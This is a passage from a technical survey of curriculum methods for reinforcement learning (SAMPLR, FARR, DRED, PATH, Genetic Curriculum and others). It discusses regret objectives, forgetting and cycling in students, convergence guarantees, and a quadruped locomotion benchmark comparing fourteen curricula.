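With realistic ice, SAMPLR did no better than naive grounding. It did better on icier tracks, and the difference was statistically significant from 40% ice upwards. Robust PLR had trained its students on less ice than domain randomisation did, probably because dry tracks allow higher returns and therefore more regret. So the curriculum made ice too rare, the opposite of the problem in the self-driving example.

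SAMPLR needs the real frequencies, or a good estimate of them, and a simulator that can be reset to any state. It also assumes that training covers every level that can occur in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that a teacher stuck on T-mazes violates this assumption, so SAMPLR does not prevent regret stagnation.

### Worst return on feasible levels

Sometimes a designer cares more about a guaranteed minimum return than about regret. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) goes back to searching for the levels where the agent's return is lowest, but only among feasible levels. Its method, FARR, treats a level as feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ there, and gives the teacher a large penalty for choosing any other level.

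Suppose the best possible return is 10 on level P and 3 on level Q, and the student gets 6 and 2. A regret teacher picks P, where the shortfall is 4. With λ = 2, FARR picks Q, where the student's return is lower. With λ = 5, FARR picks P, because Q's best possible return is below 5 and Q is no longer feasible. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting λ to the lowest return that an ideal agent would get under the conditions expected in use.

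The FARR paper uses Lava World, where a platform is surrounded by lava and the agent searches for a hidden goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps. If it enters lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. A teacher that minimises return always puts the goal in lava, so the student learns to jump in at once. Domain randomisation leads to the same behaviour because most random goals are in lava. The regret teacher also puts some goals in lava. These levels are infeasible, but their regret is not zero, because jumping in immediately loses fewer points than searching for all 20 steps. FARR's student had the best worst-case return on goals outside the lava.

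FARR also did well with three simulated robots that had to walk against horizontal forces, but it was not always necessary. Minimising the largest regret also performed well for the hopper with λ = 600 and the half-cheetah with λ = 1,000, as did domain randomisation for the hopper. FARR's drawbacks are that it requires training a separate agent on each level and that it finds its levels by random search.

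FARR would not solve the T-maze problem either. Both T-mazes are feasible, and a student that turns at random in them gets an average return of 0. It also gets 0 in the ordinary mazes if it fails them all, so learning to solve those would not improve its worst return.

### Staying close to the levels that matter

All these objectives treat the level space as given, but a simulator can usually produce many levels that the agent will never meet. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in a grid where moss tends to lie near the goal and lava far from it. The agent sees only the adjacent tiles, so it should follow the moss. Training on grids with the opposite pattern, which the simulator can also produce, teaches the agent the wrong rule.

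To measure how far a curriculum has drifted, Garcin and colleagues compare the agent's return on the levels as the curriculum selects them with its return on an even draw from the original levels:

ShiftGap = average return on the curriculum − average return on the original levels

A large gap means that the agent has become better at the curriculum than at the target levels. Even selecting among existing levels can cause such a gap. In the Procgen game Miner, PLR lowered returns on the original training levels, and adding more levels did not raise its test returns further.

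Data-regularised environment design (DRED) starts from a sample of target levels, 512 in the experiment. It trains a generative model on them and creates new levels by blending pairs from the sample. A new level can enter the buffer only if the student solves it at least once. Early in training, the student plays only the original levels, and the new ones gradually become more common.

DRED's return on 2,048 held-out levels was 1.2 times that of the best existing method. On 448 unusual layouts that still followed the moss rule, it solved about twice as many levels as domain randomisation, the best existing method there. In grids with nine times the area, it solved three times as many levels as the best existing method. ACCEL and robust PLR did poorly on the held-out levels and even on the 512 original ones.

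A version of DRED with ACCEL's random edits instead of the generative model came second on all three test sets. Performance fell significantly when this version could use edited levels freely from the start, so introducing them gradually matters as well as the generator. Garcin and colleagues deliberately made the target levels a small part of the level space, which favours DRED. If every solvable level matters equally, staying close to a sample helps less and could keep the agent away from failures it needs to fix.

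### Which objective fits which task

The choice depends on what the designer knows and which failures matter most.

| Objective | When it fits | Failures it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | One policy can do well on every level, and their real frequencies are unknown | Any failure with regret below the irreducible maximum |
| ReMiDi | Some levels require guessing, but the student can tell them apart from the rest | Failures on levels that begin like the frozen ones |
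| SAMPLR | Hidden conditions matter, and the designer knows their real frequencies | Failures in cases where the best bet loses |
| FARR | The agent needs a minimum return under all feasible conditions | Large shortfalls on levels where the return is already above the minimum |
| DRED | The designer has a sample of the target levels, which fill a small part of the level space | Failures on levels unlike the sample |

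The policy with the highest average return can fail more often than one with a lower return. In the fruit game, always choosing the banana has the highest average return but fails 70% of levels. Always choosing the apple has a lower average return but fails only 30%, so it would rank higher on a test based on success rates.

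## Do agents forget failures they had already fixed?

Once the student has learned a level, the teacher moves on to others, and the student may lose the skill and fail on that level again. This can happen because training on new levels overwrites old skills in the student's network, or because the student and teacher keep cycling through the same strategies.

Overwriting happens because each training step adjusts all of a neural network's weights, including those that earlier skills depend on. Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, point out that an agent can therefore easily forget how to beat old opponents while it learns to beat new ones.

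An agent can go in circles even if its network forgets nothing. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that an agent playing only against its latest version never settles on a strategy in this game. The T-mazes with irreducible regret can have the same effect. If the student always turns left, the teacher puts the goal on the right, and once the student turns right, the teacher moves the goal to the left. Remembering how to turn left would not help, because the student can't see which maze it is in.

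If a single policy could solve all the levels, losing a skill suggests a problem with the learning algorithm. But if no policy could solve them all, the student will keep switching between behaviors unless it chooses at random.

### A toy case with two levels

Suppose a student succeeds 20% of the time on level A and 60% on level B. Each round, the teacher picks the level with the lower success rate, or A if they are equal, and training raises the student's success rate on that level by 30 percentage points. The table shows what happens if the success rate on the other level falls by 30 points each round, and if it falls by only 10.

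| Round | A (loss of 0.3) | B (loss of 0.3) | A (loss of 0.1) | B (loss of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With a loss of 0.3, the student alternates between the same two states forever. Every round improves the weaker level, so training seems to keep fixing failures, but the total never rises above 0.8. Picking levels at random would not raise it either. With a loss of 0.1, each round adds 0.2 to the total, and both levels improve in the long run, though B temporarily dips to 0.4.

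### Testing saved checkpoints

To measure forgetting, researchers can save copies of the student during training, called checkpoints, and test each one on levels from every stage. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a paper on robot policies, arranges such results in a matrix with a row for each stage and a column for each task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a standard summary from continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks one after another:

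Forgetting = average of (best past success − final success)

The average leaves out the last stage, since the student has had no time to forget it. Here is a made-up example.

| Levels from | Success after early stage | After middle stage | After late stage | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Middle stage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Late stage | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | |

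The student has lost a third of its success on the early levels, but its average success over all three sets rose from 0.57 to 0.73 in the last stage. Forgetting is negative on the middle levels because later training improved performance there, an effect that *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) calls backward transfer. Average forgetting is only 0.1, which doesn't show the loss on the early levels, so reporting each stage separately is useful.

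Testing every old task after every update takes a lot of compute, so *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), which studies the memory of language models, tests only at checkpoints. Testing this way can miss short cycles. In the toy case with a loss of 0.3, the scores after every second round would always be 0.2 and 0.6, so the measured forgetting would be zero.

Chance causes the opposite error. Suppose a student solves a level half the time throughout training, and each of four past checkpoints plays it ten times. The best of the four scores will average about 0.66, so the formula will give a forgetting score of about 0.16 even though nothing has changed. Testing the best-scoring checkpoint again on new episodes removes this bias, as in the CVaR protocol.

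UED papers seldom measure forgetting. Most report the final student's success on held-out levels, which doesn't show whether it used to solve the levels it now fails. The closest measurement is a test of ACCEL's saved students on successive generations of the same levels, in which the last student had kept its earlier skills.

### Forgetting without cycles

One test on Sokoban came close to the full checkpoint method. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2020) trained a network to guide the search for a solution to a single hard puzzle. The paper's main example has 16 boxes. Training began with random selections of two boxes and two goals from the puzzle, and the number of each grew whenever the success rate had not improved for five iterations. The network trained only on data from the current iteration, so it never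 practised old cases again.

Feng and colleagues saved a copy of the network when it first reached 95% success with each number of Sokoban boxes, from 2 to 16, then tested every copy on 500 random cases of each size. Later copies could solve cases with more boxes but did gradually worse on cases with few. Training on larger cases probably overwrote what the network had learned on smaller ones. The losses cannot come from a teacher switching back and forth, because the curriculum only ever moved to larger cases. The curriculum still solved the full puzzle in 9.1 hours, while a specialised Sokoban program failed to solve it in 24.

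In a more recent experiment, *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting on individual tasks. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to fix software bugs, and permanently removed a task from training once the model had solved it in all eight attempts of one group. They later retested the model on 300 removed tasks from each of three datasets, with four attempts per task. A success scored 1, an ordinary failure 0, and an invalid attempt, such as one with a badly formatted command, −1.

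| Dataset | Average score at step 350 | Same tasks at step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 |

The model's high scores at step 350 show that it had mastered most of the tasks that left training. Some could still have left by luck, since a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Only the model's weights changed between the test at step 350 and the later one, so the drop of 10 to 12 points was due to forgetting.

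Part of the drop comes from invalid attempts, which rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200 on R2E-Gym. If the 25 extra ones would otherwise have succeeded, they account for about 4 of the 10 points. The rest must come from ordinary failures.

The main training score could not show the problem because it counted every removed task as solved, and 48% of the tasks had been removed by step 450. The model's success on held-out tasks also declined during training. A model with 9 billion parameters showed no such decline, although the same rule had removed 53% of its tasks by step 600. Removing mastered tasks may therefore harm some models more than others.

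### Cycles in Minecraft

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, found clear cycles in Minecraft, a game in which players mine materials and craft them into tools. They asked an agent to obtain one of 107 items at a time. Their teacher favoured items on which the agent's success rate was changing. It kept a fast-moving average of recent success, p_fast, and a slower one, p_slow, and compared two measures of learning progress:

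One-way progress = max(p_fast − p_slow, 0)

Two-way progress = |p_fast − p_slow|

Suppose the agent is forgetting how to obtain an item, so p_fast has fallen to 0.45 while p_slow is still 0.55. A teacher that uses one-way progress ignores the item because its progress is zero, but under two-way progress the item scores 0.1 and can return to training.

With the one-way measure, a small improvement could start a cycle. For example, if the agent got better at collecting saplings, the teacher selected saplings more often. The agent then spent more time above ground and improved at other surface items, so the teacher selected those more often too, while the agent forgot how to obtain underground items. Only 24 of the 107 items were on the surface, so the number of items it could obtain fell sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the teacher detected some progress on underground items and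 the agent recovered.

The two-way measure prevented these cycles. Its agent obtained 82 different items, each more than 5% of the time, compared with 79 for the one-way measure and about 70 for random choice with the same exploration bonus. These counts understate the advantage over the one-way measure, because the one-way agent repeatedly forgot how to obtain many items. Each figure comes from one 21-day run on 32 graphics processors, although Kanitscheider and colleagues report little variation between runs.

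The agent relearned the underground items quickly, so its network had probably retained much of the skill. A drop in success therefore doesn't prove that training has completely erased a skill.

A teacher can detect forgetting only on tasks it still samples. Kanitscheider and colleagues gave about 90% of the training to the fifth of tasks with the most progress and the rest to the others. They also gave more weight to changes at low success rates, because they wanted the agent to learn as many tasks as possible. This weighting makes the teacher slower to react when the success rate starts to fall on a task the agent had solved reliably.

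### Keeping old levels in training

The simplest remedy is to give every task a minimum chance of selection. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) does this in its method, HAP. The teacher in HAP earns reward when the student fails, so without the minimum it would almost stop choosing tasks the student has mastered. HAP uses a fixed minimum rather than a teacher that learns when to bring old tasks back, because learning this often made training oscillate.

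The table compares HAP's success rates with the best rates among the other algorithms in a grid world and two games inspired by Minecraft.

| Environment | Easy tasks: HAP / best other | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.46 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| CRAFT | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.27 |
| Crafter | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.52 |

HAP led on the middle tasks but was slightly behind on easy ones in all three environments. It may have forgotten some easy skills despite the minimum, or it may never have learned them as fully. The final scores are not enough to determine which happened.

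Guaranteeing every level a minimum share of training also takes up much of the training when there are many levels. With 4,000 levels, a minimum of 0.01% each would use up 40% of it. PLR's staleness term avoids this problem, but it protects only levels still in the buffer, and a mastered level is likely to be removed because its score is low.

Replay may also fail to protect a skill if the network is in poor condition. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* tested this in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles of different sizes. PLR trained students first on small puzzles, then on medium ones, then on small ones again, and kept its buffer throughout. In the last stage, an ordinary student lost much of its earlier gains on held-out medium puzzles.

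A stabilised student kept more of its gains. Unlike the other student, it had a limit on the size of its network weights during training and a value function that predicted probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single number. Both students used the same replay rule, so extra practice on old levels does not explain the difference. According to the paper, its test cannot distinguish forgetting from interference between tasks or a declining ability to learn.

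Stabilisation also helped when students trained for longer on small puzzles. Between 2 and 5 billion steps, the ordinary student's return declined while the stabilised student's continued to rise. The same changes improved students trained by domain randomisation, so the network problem also occurs without an adaptive teacher.

### Learning from past opponents

In competitive games, the usual remedy for cycles is to keep old opponents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes fictitious play, in which each player learns the best response to its opponent's average past behaviour. In certain classes of games, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, but their latest strategies may not. In Matching Pennies, for instance, the averages approach half heads and half tails, while a player's latest best response is still usually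 all heads or all tails, which an opponent could exploit.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) tested self-play without a pool of old opponents. When agents trained only against their latest copy, almost every checkpoint cycled between beating and losing to earlier and later ones. The cycles disappeared when agents trained against opponents drawn evenly from the full history of copies.

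Drawing opponents evenly from past students wastes many games on weak ones, as Samvelyan notes. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead weights each opponent by the student's win rate x against it. The weight can be (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the hardest opponents, or x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched ones. Both give no weight to an opponent that the student always beats. MAESTRO avoids this by giving every past student a minimum chance of selection.

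Training against a pool of opponents doesn't solve the problem of overwriting. Qin and colleagues note that an agent needs many games to learn to exploit a wide range of opponents. To address this, they developed a version of fictitious play with expanding models, which reduced forgetting in a simple form of poker, a treasure-hunting game and a small strategy game.

### Keeping old policies in a mixture

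Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, keep the old students as well. A large language model writes both environments and policies as Python programs, so there is no student network for new training to overwrite. COvolve repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes several variations of the latest policy, and COvolve stores the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. COvolve tests every stored policy in every stored environment, with 100 episodes per pair.
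3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the highest success in its worst stored environment.
4. The language model writes several variations of the newest environment, and COvolve stores the one where this mixture does worst.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks one policy at random, using the probabilities in the mixture. The made-up success rates below show how this works with two policies and two environments.

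| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| New policy | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mixture: 1/3 old, 2/3 new | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mixture's lowest success rate is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the new policy alone. Sygkounas and colleagues' claim that the mixture ensures the agent does not forget earlier environments is only partly true. The old policy still solves the old environment every time, but the agent solves it only 60% of the time because it often picks the new policy, so its forgetting by the checkpoint measure is 0.4. If the agent could recognise the environment and choose the right policy, it would score 1.0 in the old environment and 0.8 in the new one.

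Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve on mazes with keys and doors, navigation around obstacles, and simulated driving. The latest policy alone did worse in earlier environments, while the mixture maintained its performance as the collection grew. These results come from one representative run, with a second in the appendix, because scores can't be averaged across runs that create different environments.

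In three standard mazes that neither run had used, the latest policy and COvolve's mixture succeeded every time, while an equal mixture of all policies succeeded only 62% to 86% of the time. In an unseen town in the driving simulator, COvolve's mixture scored 0.71, the latest policy 0.62 and the equal mixture 0.13. Storing old policies is therefore not enough, because using them too often can do more harm than forgetting. COvolve's small lead over the latest policy in the driving test comes from only two runs.

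### When does the teacher–student game settle?

The guarantees for PAIRED and robust PLR hold only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues propose a method called NCC (nonconvex-concave optimisation) and prove that training converges under certain assumptions.

NCC's teacher does not build levels. It assigns a probability yᵢ to each level in a fixed set and tries to maximise

Σ yᵢ · regretᵢ + α · H(y), where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

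The student tries to minimise the same quantity. The entropy H(y) is highest when all levels are equally likely, and α sets its weight. With this term, the teacher's best probabilities are proportional to exp(regretᵢ/α), so they change smoothly as the student learns.

In the toy case, the student's regret starts at 0.8 on level A and 0.4 on level B. Without the entropy term, the teacher would put all the training on A. With α = 0.4, it puts 73% on A and 27% on B. If each round divides its training this way, with the loss still at 0.3, the success rates move from 0.2 and 0.6 to about 0.34 and 0.46, then 0.38 and 0.42, and settle at 0.4 each. The cycle has ended, but the two success rates still add up to 0.8, so convergence alone doesn't reduce failures.

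The proof makes these assumptions:

- The number of levels and the length of episodes are finite, and states and rewards are bounded.
- The student's policy changes smoothly with its network weights, and every action keeps a minimum probability.
- Every level keeps a minimum probability, much as in HAP.
- The teacher scores levels by regret or by negative return, so that its gain is the student's loss.

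The teacher must also learn much faster than the student, so that its probabilities stay close to the best response. Under these conditions, NCC finds a policy at which the slope of the student's worst-case objective is smaller than any chosen value ε. The number of steps needed is at most of the order

Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴)

Here Δ measures how far the first policy is from the best one, and ℓ limits how quickly the slope can change. When ε is very small, the second term dominates, and halving ε takes about 16 times as many steps.

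A small slope means slight changes to the policy would barely help, but a very different policy might still do much better. The guarantee also covers the best policy found during training, not the last one, so a student could reach a good policy and then lose it. This is another reason to save checkpoints.

Monette and colleagues relaxed several of the assumptions in practice because meeting them made performance worse. Their practical method trains with PPO and usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones, so the proof no longer applies. They compared it with earlier methods over ten runs each:

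- In mazes with up to 60 walls, NCC with exact regret did far better than the other methods on the worst solvable levels.
- In XLand-Minigrid, NCC clearly beat earlier methods, but only when it scored levels by learnability, which breaks the assumption that the teacher gains what the student loses.
- In Craftax, a survival game, NCC with a more general form of learnability beat the best earlier method. SFL did about as well with the same score, so the score probably mattered more than NCC's way of choosing probabilities.

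These tests measured how well students performed, but not how much worse they had become on levels from earlier in training. NCC's better results on the worst mazes could therefore come from forgetting less, learning more in the first place, or both.

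## Do these curricula leave fewer failures inside the level space they train on?

On new random levels, most UED students fail less often than students trained by domain randomisation over the whole level space. The advantage shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when domain randomisation uses levels of suitable difficulty. The broadest evidence is Gilewicz and colleagues' October 2026 quadruped benchmark, which compares fourteen curricula on five simulated robots.

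### Fourteen curricula, one student

The robots were W01-TEK, built at a Polish university, and models of Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot. Each had to follow a commanded walking speed and direction without seeing the terrain. An episode counted as a success if the robot never fell and finished far enough from its starting point, relative to its size.

Gilewicz and colleagues graded the difficulty of random levels by shrinking their settings towards flat ground:

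Level at difficulty d = flat + d · (random level − flat)

At d = 0.25, for example, a 4 cm step becomes a 1 cm step. The main test used 2,048 random levels at this difficulty because most of the robots, however they were trained, could rarely cross terrain at d = 1.

The curricula fall into five families:

- Domain randomisation has three versions. One draws levels from the full range, one draws only easy levels (d = 0.1), and one gives each level a random difficulty.
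- The terrain ladder adapts a common practice in training legged robots. Each of 256 training slots keeps one random level for the whole run and varies its difficulty in steps of 0.1. The level gets harder when at least half of the 32 robots on it succeed, and easier when they cover less than half the commanded distance.
- Robust PLR scores levels by positive value loss (PVL) or by learnability. Gilewicz and colleagues call the second version SFL, although it keeps PLR's buffer instead of regularly drawing a new set of levels.
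- ACCEL starts from the same easy levels as the second kind of domain randomisation. One of its three variants scores levels by learning progress, the change in return since the student's last visit.
- PAIRED also has three variants, two of which add behaviour cloning.

Every curriculum trained the same PPO student, for 300 million steps on W01-TEK and 1 billion on the other robots. Each curriculum was run five times on each robot, for 350 runs in total. The table gives the average success rates at d = 0.25.

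| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full range | 84.5% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 20.9% | 14.9% |
| Random easy levels | 90.2% | 61.6% | 33.2% | 59.5% | 14.1% |
| Random mixed difficulty | 89.9% | 61.2% | 25.9% | 36.4% | 16.2% |
| Terrain ladder | 87.7% | 62.3% | 34.1% | 60.1% | 16.5% |
| Robust PLR | 86.9% | 45.9% | 23.7% | 33.5% | 14.3% |
| SFL | 86.3% | 45.1% | 22.0% | 31.1% | 17.0% |
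| ACCEL | 90.5% | 53.7% | 27.8% | 54.7% | 17.4% |
| ACCEL, learning progress | 89.9% | 64.0% | 28.0% | 59.0% | 14.8% |
| PAIRED | 81.7% | 28.9% | 11.3% | 23.0% | 17.6% |

Some of the remaining failures come from the commands rather than the terrain. Because the commands include turning, even a Go1 that followed them perfectly would end up far enough from its start to succeed on only about 70% of levels. The best Go1 students succeeded on 62% to 64%, so they had little room left to improve.

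### What the easy levels show

Robust PLR and full-range domain randomisation draw their levels from the same source, so the gap between them measures the effect of selecting levels by PVL. Selection reduced failures on Go1 and Barkour, where the gaps were 11 points and almost 13 points, both statistically significant. It brought no significant improvement on the other three robots.

Drawing easier levels helped much more, raising success on Go1 by 27 points without any scores or buffer. ACCEL, which adds selection and editing to the same easy levels, had a success rate 8 points lower than training on the easy levels alone. A study that compared ACCEL only with full-range domain randomisation could easily have credited the resulting 19-point gain to regret.

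The main test may favour easy training because d = 0.25 is close to d = 0.1. However, easy training also did better at full difficulty, the distribution that ordinary domain randomisation trains on. Go1 students trained only on easy levels succeeded 13.2% of the time there, compared with 3.9% for students trained only on full-range levels. Students that start on hard ground probably fall too soon to learn much.

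ACCEL did better than training on easy levels alone, both at full difficulty on W01-TEK, Go1, Go2 and Barkour and on the held-out terrain for all five robots. Part of this gain may come simply from training on harder levels, which ACCEL reaches through its edits. Random mixed difficulty also includes harder levels, and it nearly matched ACCEL at full difficulty on Go1 (15.8% against 16.0%). But it did worse than ACCEL on the held-out terrain for every robot except W01-TEK, which is some evidence that choosing the levels also helps.

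The terrain ladder did well on both kinds of test without estimating regret. Five robots and four tests (d = 0.25, d = 0.5, full difficulty and held-out terrain) give 20 comparisons. The ladder was best or not significantly below the best in 13 of them, ACCEL in 11, and full-range domain randomisation and robust PLR in none.

### The worst quarter and the hardest terrain

A method could raise its average by improving on easy levels while getting worse on hard ones. To check for this, Gilewicz and colleagues measured success on each student's worst quarter of the d = 0.25 levels, using cross-fitting to avoid selection bias. On every robot except Spot, every method in the top group for the worst quarter was also in the top group for the average.

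On Go1, for instance, success on the worst quarter of levels was 27.4% for full-range domain randomisation, 41.1% for robust PLR, 50.1% for ACCEL, 60.4% for random easy levels and 60.9% for the ladder. The methods rank in the same order across all levels, so the better ones did not raise their averages by doing worse on the hardest quarter. But a quarter is more than 500 levels, so this measure could miss new failures on a few dozen of them.

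At full difficulty, most attempts still failed. The best success rate was 43.5% on W01-TEK and 19.1% on Go1, both with the ladder, and no method exceeded 5.0% on the other three robots. Impossible terrain explains only some of these failures, since restricting the Go1 test to levels that some student had crossed at least once raised the ladder's success only to 21.4%. Many failures remain even after allowing for the turning commands.

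### How Barkour's failures moved from gaps to steps

Barkour's ranking changed a lot on the seven families of held-out terrain. The first three columns below give success rates. For the last two, Gilewicz and colleagues varied one feature at a time on otherwise flat ground and found the largest size that the students crossed half the time. Lengths are for a standard-size robot.

| Method | Random levels | Worst quarter | Held-out terrain | Step up | Gap |
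|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full range | 20.9% | 13.4% | 22.3% | 3.1 cm | 0 cm |
| Random easy levels | 59.5% | 48.4% | 28.3% | 3.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Terrain ladder | 60.1% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 3.9 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Robust PLR | 33.5% | 21.7% | 37.0% | 3.8 cm | 0 cm |
| SFL | 31.1% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 4.4 cm | 0 cm |
| ACCEL | 54.7% | 45.4% | 38.3% | 3.5 cm | 1.0 cm |

SFL's students solved only about half as many random levels as students trained on easy ones, but they did best on the held-out terrain. The reason may be that they climbed the highest steps but could not cross even the narrowest gap tested, 1 cm (last two columns). Nearly every random level contains gaps, while only one of the seven held-out families does. Of the fourteen curricula, every one whose Barkour students could cross a gap solved more than half of the random levels, and none of the others solved more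 than 37%.

Switching from random easy levels to SFL would therefore reduce Barkour's failures on steps and increase them on gaps. A designer would see a large loss if they tested only on random levels and a large gain if they tested only on the held-out terrain. In contrast, switching from full-range domain randomisation to the ladder reduced failures without an obvious increase elsewhere. Students trained with the ladder did better on all seven features that Gilewicz and colleagues varied, including slopes and rough ground.

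Results on one robot also poorly predict results on another. PAIRED with two-way cloning did best in every test on Spot, with 23.2% on the held-out terrain, but its Go2 students succeeded only 0.2% of the time at d = 0.25.

### Did every method get a fair chance?

The methods had the same step budget, but their students did not all train for the same number of steps. PLR and ACCEL use a fifth to a quarter of their steps to score levels, during which the student does not learn, so ACCEL trained its Go1 students on 786 million steps instead of 1 billion. Go1 and Barkour students were still improving when training stopped, so a longer run could narrow ACCEL's gap to random easy levels. PAIRED used twice as much simulation as the other methods, because its second student's steps did not count towards the budget, but it still did worse than robust PLR on every robot except Spot.

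Five runs are enough to show the largest differences, such as the one between easy and full-range levels on Go1, but not to rank methods that are a few points apart. On Go2, where some students never learned to walk, the standard deviation between runs reached 12.7 points. The top groups also come from many significance tests with no correction for multiple comparisons, so some methods may be in or out of a top group by chance. All replay methods used the same buffer settings, and tuning these for each robot might change their ranking.

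### Mazes, where random levels are a strong baseline

Full-range domain randomisation does much better in simpler tasks. Gilewicz and colleagues note that Coward, Beukman and Foerster found it to be a strong baseline in two-dimensional tasks when they reimplemented several UED methods in JaxUED, a 2024 software library. Rutherford and colleagues reported the same when they introduced SFL.

This leaves UED with few failures to remove, as Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested four methods on 1,000 random mazes with up to 60 blocks and 1,000 random terrains for the two-legged walker. Each method had five runs of 20,000 updates.

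| Method | Random mazes solved | Random terrains solved |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 95.0% | 1% |
| PLR | 97.7% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | 4% |
| PATH | 99.4% | 11% |

In the mazes, PLR and ACCEL failed about half as often as domain randomisation, and PATH, Liu and Chen's own method, failed just over a tenth as often. PATH solved 99.4% of the mazes, so at most 0.6% were impossible and nearly all the other methods' failures were avoidable. On ten hand-made mazes, PATH's average solve rate was about 98%, compared with around 80% for PLR and ACCEL.

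PATH arranges levels in a graph whose arrows lead from easier levels to harder ones. In the mazes, each path starts from an empty room, and every step along it adds between one and five blocks, up to 60. PATH follows many paths at once:

1. It picks some of the current levels at random and trains the student on them.
2. If the student's average return on a level is high enough, the path moves on to a harder level.
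3. If the student has trained on a level a set number of times without reaching that mark, PATH abandons the path and starts a new one.
4. After enough paths have ended, PATH begins to favour levels with high PVL and follows several new paths from each level the student masters.

In the mazes, PATH never reached the fourth step, so estimated regret did not contribute to its success. The first three steps form a ladder much like the one in the quadruped benchmark, with a success test that determines when the difficulty increases.

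Regret did help on the walker, where PATH switched to the fourth step after about 8,000 updates. Liu and Chen compared the full method with a version that never switched and one that used PVL from the start. On terrain with gaps, the version that never switched improved quickly and then levelled off, while the one that used PVL from the start improved slowly at first and eventually overtook it. The full method did better than both, and also did best on the random terrains. PVL was therefore more useful for finding what the student had missed than for guiding it at the beginning.

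Liu and Chen gave each method the same number of updates. This does not favour PATH in the mazes, because ACCEL also plays extra levels for scoring. On the walker, PATH's updates take nearly twice as long once it has switched, so its lead there would probably be smaller at equal running time. PATH also needs a designer who knows which changes make a level harder.

### Training only on failures

Genetic Curriculum (Song and Schneider, 2022) relies on failures more directly. It represents each level as the sequence of numbers that the simulator would otherwise draw at random, such as the size of each obstacle or the moment when a motor weakens. Before each stage of training, it tests the current student on 100 random levels and keeps the ones the student fails. It then combines sections of their sequences into new levels, sometimes adding a random section, and tests the student on those. Once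 it has collected 100 or 300 failed levels, depending on the task, it trains the student only on them.

Song and Schneider measured how often the trained students failed on 1,000 to 2,500 random levels. The baseline is the same learning algorithm trained on random levels, and ± gives the standard error.

| Task | Runs | Random levels | Genetic Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, obstacles | 3 | 10.20 ± 0.71% | 3.96 ± 0.37% |
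| Two-legged walker, weak motors | 3 | 3.62 ± 0.58% | 2.16 ± 0.45% |
| Lunar lander, weak engines | 10 | 5.19 ± 1.20% | 0.64 ± 0.02% |
| Walker with payload, weak motors | 10 | 4.31 ± 1.00% | 2.35 ± 1.11% |
| Hopper with payload, weak motors | 10 | 12.99 ± 3.52% | 7.30 ± 2.79% |

The failure rate fell in all five tasks, by a factor of 1.7 to 8. The drops on the obstacle course and the lunar lander are large compared with the standard errors, but those in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Average returns barely reflected the improvement. On the walker with weak motors, the failure rate fell by 40% while the average return went from 300.9 to 300.0.

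The method's success depends on how it finds the failures. In a second experiment on the obstacle course, Song and Schneider replaced the bred levels with random levels that the student had failed. The failure rate rose to 24.5%, more than twice the rate with ordinary random training. Repeating one failed level at a time raised it to 33.3%.

Song and Schneider suggest that bred levels work better because they share sections, so a skill learned on one carries over to the next. By their measure, consecutive bred levels differed less than half as much as consecutive random failures did. The experiment doesn't show which levels the students trained on random failures were failing. Those students may have lost skills, or never learned the ordinary levels properly because those levels dropped out of training as soon as the student passed them. Either way, a student can end up failing more levels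 even when the teacher correctly finds its failures.

The researchers also trained new students from scratch on levels that a trained student consistently failed. The new students learned to solve them, so these were residual failures on solvable levels. But Song and Schneider struggled to find a single policy that solved every level, whichever random seed they used. Some of the failures may therefore persist because the student has to start failing one level in order to solve another.

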